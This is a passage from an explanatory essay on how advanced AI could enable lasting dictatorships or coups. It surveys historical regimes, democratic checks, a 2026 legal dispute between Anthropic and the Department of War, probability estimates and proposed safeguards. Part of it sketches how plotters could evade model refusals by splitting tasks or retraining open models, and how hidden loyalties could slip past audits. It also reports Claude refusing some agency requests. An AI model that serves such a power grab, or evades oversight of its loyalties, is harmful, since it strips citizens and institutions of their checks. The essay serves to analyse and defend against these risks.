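These figures support Caplan's emphasis on the outside world. As long as independent countries have comparable technology, AI could plausibly produce dictatorships that last several generations, but the case for much longer rule is weak. If one state or a single AI system dominated the world, the main remaining threats to its rule would be shared flaws, quarrels at the top and changes of mind, and there is no data on how often those would bring it down.

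### The record of predictions

People who declared a regime permanent have usually been wrong. Hitler's supporters spoke of a thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained, but it opened that November. Outsiders have made the same mistake. Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in 1979 that nothing in the century's history gave grounds to expect radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Gorbachev took office six years later and began to reform the Soviet Union.

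This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that AI will make a regime permanent. But predictions of collapse have often been wrong too. Many experts expected North Korea to fall during the famine of the 1990s, and in 2001 the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* that the Communist Party would lose power within about a decade. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* states that all totalitarian regimes have eventually succumbed to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change in values, though North Korea is the obvious exception so far.

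### Comfortable rule and harsh rule

Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes have been much more durable than totalitarian ones. Many provide a reasonable standard of living, so their officials can travel abroad without becoming badly disillusioned, and their countries can trade with others and learn from them. Singapore's governing party has been in power since 1959, with regular elections, rising incomes and tight limits on its opponents. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and its predecessors held the presidency for 71 years, mostly by sharing out jobs and favours, though they also used force.

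Keeping people comfortable doesn't guarantee that a regime will survive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that peace and growth did not help autocrats with small coalitions stay in power. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly under dictators, and by the late 1980s each had a large, educated middle class that demanded a say in government. Harsh rule can also last, as it has in North Korea.

A ruler with advanced AI would probably be safer keeping people comfortable. The South Korean protesters of 1987 included office workers whom the economy needed, but people living on payments from an automated state could not threaten to stop working. Growth would make the payments easy to afford. A ruler who inherited a rich, quiet country would also have less reason to change it, because he would not face the evidence of failure that Gorbachev did. Of all the outcomes in which people keep control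 of AI, the rich country with honest elections may therefore be the hardest to reverse, since few of its citizens would want to try.

The comfort might end long before the rule did. Living standards in Romania rose for much of the 1970s under Nicolae Ceaușescu. In the 1980s, to pay off the country's foreign debts, he exported food that Romanians needed and cut heating in their homes to save fuel. He stayed in power until December 1989, when the army stopped defending him.

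## Whether existing institutions would prevent it

Romania's army abandoned Ceaușescu only after he had ruled for 24 years. Democratic institutions ought to stop a would-be dictator much sooner, and South Korea's did so in one night. On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff piled furniture against the doors while members climbed the fence. By about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon backed down before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

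The soldiers who reached the building mostly avoided using force. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not complied. Yoon denied giving the order. Machines given that order could probably have emptied the chamber before the vote.

In 1788 James Madison asked whether "parchment barriers", written limits on power, would hold back people who wanted more power. He thought they would not, and wanted the people in each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. In *These Parchment Barriers*, the essay that launched his team's blog at OpenAI, Ball asks the same question about a state that can run without many people. He thinks concentration of power is, in the long run, the most serious kind of risk from AI.

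### The checks one by one

Elections let voters remove a leader before his hold on power is complete. Polish voters did this in October 2023, after eight years in which the governing party had weakened the courts. But this works only if the votes are counted honestly. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than his margin of defeat in the state. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. Software that kept the voter rolls and added up the results would block such a request only if its makers had built it to. Elections are also years apart, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

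AI could also strengthen elections. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that voters could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would work badly if a company allied with the politicians supplied the voters' AI.

Courts can declare a leader's orders illegal. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back at once. But judges command no troops, and even the marshals who enforce American court orders work for the executive. A ruling therefore stops a president only if he accepts it or his officials obey the judges instead of him. Courts are also slow, and 55 days is fast for them. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar said that checks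 and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and might not carry over to much faster AI workforces.

Legislatures pass laws, control public money and can remove a leader. In the United States, the House has impeached three presidents, but the Senate has convicted none. Control of money is a stronger check on a government that has to pay soldiers and officials every month. A president who already had many robots could keep using them for some time without a new budget, although they would need electricity and repairs.

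Federalism divides power among governments with their own officials. More than 10,000 local jurisdictions run American elections, so a plotter would have to corrupt many of them. State governors also command their own National Guard troops, though a president can take these over. Eisenhower did so in 1957, when the governor of Arkansas was using the Guard to keep nine black students out of a white school. As that case shows, states can also use their power to oppress their own residents. If most states bought their election and police software from one company, whoever controlled that company might be able to bypass all of them.

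American military officers swear to defend the Constitution and, unlike enlisted soldiers, do not swear to obey the president. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* points out that automated weapons would remove the possibility of mutiny against unlawful orders. Human refusal is also an unreliable check, because it fails unless enough others refuse too. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and other units killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

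Dictators usually choose loyal officers over able ones, because the generals who win wars are also the best placed to stage a coup. As a result, the state is run badly. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article with the security expert Bruce Schneier on how AI might let dictators escape this choice, by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. He doubts this will be easy. One of his examples, China's Zero Trust system, compared government databases to find corrupt officials. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that the system had caught 8,721 of them. It also reported that many local governments had switched the system off, so the officials it watched still had enough power to get rid of it.

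Journalists can expose a plot while other people still have time to act, but they usually need a source inside. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-ranking official, secretly helped *The Washington Post* report on Watergate, and President Nixon resigned 26 months after the burglary. An office in which AI did most of the work would have fewer people who could leak.

Rival companies could warn the public about a plot and give its opponents AI of similar quality. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. She compares defence against AI to policing, since officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. People will increasingly need AI to repair software, detect fraud and stop hostile drones. If one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, nobody could reliably police that company.

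Rival states can shelter exiles, cut off supplies or fight. This check depends less than any other on people inside the country refusing orders. But foreign governments often prefer a friendly dictator to an unfriendly democracy, and fear of a foreign rival is one of the most common reasons leaders give for taking emergency powers.

### The record of rich, old democracies

In the past these checks have worked very well in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever broken down with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 prices (roughly $18,000 today), which was Argentina's level just before its 1976 coup. Thirty-two democracies had spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 had fallen.

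By a standard statistical rule, 736 years without a breakdown is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a breakdown over fifty years would be 18 per cent. The record has also been broken by at least one measure, since V-Dem reclassified Hungary, a much richer country than Argentina had been, as an electoral autocracy in 2020.

Daniel Treisman, who co-wrote *Spin Dictators*, reexamined the historical data in 2023 and found that wealth and long experience of democracy both go with a much lower risk of breakdown, so that by past standards a collapse in a country like the United States would be extremely unlikely. But V-Dem's 2026 report stopped counting the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. It still qualifies as an electoral democracy, but the limits on the executive that distinguish a liberal democracy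 are the checks that matter most against a power grab by a president.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned such findings in 2024. V-Dem's scores rely heavily on experts' judgements, and experts may have become gloomier as news coverage of threats to democracy grew. Little and Meng looked instead at things that can be counted, such as how often governing parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that their experts had not become stricter, and that leaders now weaken democracy in subtle ways that these counts miss.

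The disagreement is about the world as a whole and leaves little doubt about Turkey or Venezuela. But both methods could miss the future that Hadshar describes. The rich country in her scenario holds honest elections and may well change its governing party, so it would look healthy in Little and Meng's counts. V-Dem's experts would notice the problem only if they knew that elected officials no longer made the important decisions.

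### Would the record carry over?

A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. Przeworski later proposed that rich democracies last because people in them live fairly well even when their party loses an election. Fighting for permanent power could gain them somewhat more, but they might lose and end up much worse off.

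AI could strengthen one half of this explanation by making everyone richer, so that losing an election would hurt even less. But it could weaken the other half by giving a leader an obedient automated army, which would make trying to seize permanent power much less risky. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions reliably serve people only while the institutions need those people, the entire record comes from conditions that AI may end.

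They may be overstating this. Old democracies probably also survive because their citizens and officials are used to obeying the constitution and expect others to do the same, and these habits would not vanish as soon as machines could do officials' jobs. Their record of survival should remain a good guide while people staff the armies, ministries and courts. It should become a worse one as fewer people's cooperation is needed, though it can't show how quickly that would happen.

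### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, tested several of these checks. Ball describes the dispute's early history in the Persuasion interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic signed a contract in June 2024 that let the department use Claude in classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. The contract restricted its use for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that identify, track and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept those restrictions.

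That autumn a senior official, Emil Michael, decided the restrictions were too burdensome. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic held to its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the department's contractors from using its products in at least some of their work. Governments usually reserve such measures for companies like Huawei, which Ball's interviewer described as effectively under the Chinese state's control.

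The government has a serious argument for refusing Anthropic's terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, opposes the designation but says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused the terms too. He imagines Elon Musk offering the military Starlink but reserving the right to cut it off if he decided that Congress had not authorised a war. Most people would agree with that condition, but an army can't rely on equipment that a private citizen may switch off. The president was also elected, unlike Anthropic.

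Patel thinks this justified only ending the contract. He objects that the government threatened to destroy a company for refusing to sell on its terms. Amazon, Google and others would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, which would become very difficult once AI had helped write most of their software. He thinks that if the government forced technology companies to choose, many might keep the AI and give up the Pentagon's business, which is a tiny part of their revenue.

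Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

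The Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared people might die if Claude stopped cooperating during a battle. The majority found this reasonable and held that the second law, unlike the first, did not require the company to have bad intentions. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

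In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he made the formal finding, which suggested to them that the reasons came afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The technology trade group CCIA also criticised the ruling, though its members include Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*). On 18 November the administration urged the full court not to rehear the case, arguing that it raised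 no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Anthropic was able to challenge the government in court even though the president's officials disliked the company, and one of two courts ruled against the government. Anthropic also survived well enough to sell shares to the public in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But the first full ruling took five months, and the company's victory did not free it from the ban. Competition did less to restrain the government. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman said that this agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

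Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot", which seems right, though it showed two dangers. A government punished a company for trying to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company tried to decide for itself what an elected government could do with a tool of war. Congress could have settled both issues with a law on these uses, but it had not passed one.

### Putting numbers on the routes

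The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) has tried to estimate how likely institutions as a whole are to fail. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. It combines gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

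The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence is developed this century and that alignment succeeds. Someone who thought superintelligence this century was 60 per cent likely, and that alignment would then succeed half the time, would multiply 23 per cent by both probabilities and get about 7 per cent. That figure leaves out cases in which people gain control with AI that is only partly aligned.

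In nonplus's estimate, heads of government play a part in most of the risk. One of the two largest routes begins when a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. The leaders of AI companies acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points. According to nonplus, this is mainly because governments can notice a company growing dangerously strong and intervene.

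This fits the evidence on company coups, and the Anthropic dispute shows how much a government can harm a company with one administrative decision. Heads of government are more dangerous because they already command the organisation that would stop everyone else. If a president and a company worked together, the government would no longer restrain the company, which would no longer have a reason to refuse the president.

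Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such figures. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reissued in 2026, is about human extinction, but much of it applies here. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events or reliable theory to work from, so they have only personal judgement, and putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

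Personal judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. Estimates from a model built on guesses can vary just as much. If a plot needs four things to go right, someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance will estimate a 6 per cent chance for the whole plot, while someone who gives each a 75 per cent chance will estimate 32 per cent.

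The criticism is somewhat weaker for power concentration than for extinction, because at least part of the estimate could rest on data from hundreds of coups and many cases of backsliding. A legislature also has to decide how much to worry, whether or not it has an estimate. The ranking of the routes is probably the most useful part of nonplus's post, because it can change what people do. If heads of government are the main danger, a safeguard that gives them more control over AI companies may make matters worse. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also recommends studying the actual paths to disaster. It predicts that the new risks will usually resemble old ones and that the remedies will be less sweeping than alarmed people suppose.

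Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations change their work to use it. Factories took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals, courts and armies adopt new tools especially slowly because mistakes there can do so much harm. On this view, legislators would see automated forces arrive over decades and could set rules for them during that time.

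Most of the economy may well change that slowly. But a plotter would need only a small part of an army to be automated, and military competition can speed up adoption. Less than two years passed between the first classified contract for Claude and a fight over autonomous weapons. AI companies have also been quick to automate their own work. The argument for slow change is therefore a good reason to doubt that a handful of people will soon own everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few automated battalions could exist before there were adequate laws to govern them.

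### Safeguards and how they could fail

Forethought sorts its proposals against AI-enabled coups into rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures that enforce the rules, and steps that give several groups the power to prevent a coup. A rule might forbid military AI to act inside the country unless officials from two branches of government agreed. Such a rule would most obviously fail if it had an exception for emergencies, since a plotter can declare an emergency. A vague rule also fails. For example, a rule that allows "all lawful uses" permits whatever the law has not yet prohibited, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to say what that is.

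Auditors looking for secret loyalties need access to more than a model's answers, and even a thorough audit covers only the version they examined. If engineers changed the model afterwards, the army might install a version that nobody had checked. A digital fingerprint of the model's files would reveal the change if somebody outside the chain of command could compare the installed version's fingerprint with the audited version's.

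The usefulness of an audit also depends on who receives the results. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the White House accord because the audits go to the companies' own boards and no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. That arrangement might catch an engineer who had planted a loyalty in a model, but it would do little about a chief executive who had done the same and had friends on the board.

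Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that judges and legislators can keep up with the executive. This would help a committee reading ten thousand pages of military contracts in a week. But the executive could still have more computing power or earlier access to the newest models. In August 2026 Leicht said American officials were already limiting some frontier models to small groups of trusted partners for security reasons. A president could use the same reasons to deny the opposition access.

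Buying from several suppliers prevents one company's hidden loyalty or software flaw from spreading through a whole army. But four equal suppliers would still each provide a quarter of the machines, and in the earlier example a tenth of an army was enough if the rest stood aside. A government also chooses its suppliers, so it can exclude the company with the strictest conditions and still buy from several others, with fewer limits.

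Training AI models to refuse would restore some of the protection lost when they replace people who could refuse orders. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 instructs it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A plotter might also divide the work into tasks that look innocent, so that one copy of a model listed legislators' addresses and another planned a delivery route. He could also retrain an openly available model until it stopped refusing.

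The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal difficulty. The majority accepted Claude's past refusals as evidence that it was a security risk, regardless of Anthropic's motives. A company that trained its models to disobey an unlawful presidential order would give the government the same kind of evidence. The former officials similarly warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

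Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work inside an AI company and see its models before the public does. OpenAI has begun to accept some, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls them only "somewhat embedded". On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require such evaluators as part of a plan for AI legislation. He also wants risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory tests, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Under his plan, the government could block a model's training as well as its release.

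Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the inspectors would come from a safety movement tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. It gives no example of an evaluator who was lenient with the company. But inspectors who depend on a company for access or income have a reason to be lenient. A public body could choose and pay them instead, though the head of government might influence that body. A president who could block training on safety grounds could also hold back every company except the one helping him, which would make one of nonplus's two largest routes easier. Giving the decision to an agency whose leaders he can't dismiss, with an appeal to the courts, would reduce this danger but slow decisions.

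### What the law covers

Existing laws deal mainly with accidents, crime and misuse by companies or their customers.

| Law | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places; makes developers of the most powerful general models assess serious risks and report incidents | AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes |
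| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers; covers risks from models they use internally | Lawful activity of the federal government; harms below a high threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Places similar duties on large developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |

The European law would make it harder for an elected leader to build a domestic surveillance system under ordinary police powers. But it would not stop the leader from ordering a robot army, because member states did not want the EU to regulate their defence.

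California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A bloodless takeover in which robots surrounded a parliament might not qualify. The law's whistleblower protection could still help, as long as AI companies have human employees, because it would give an employee who discovered a hidden loyalty a safer way to report it. A state such as California can fine an AI company, but it can't control how the Department of War uses a model it has bought.

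Congress could pass laws to prevent such entrenchment. The Democrats, who take control of it in January 2027, want to act on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). A law limiting what a president may order AI to do would need that president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.
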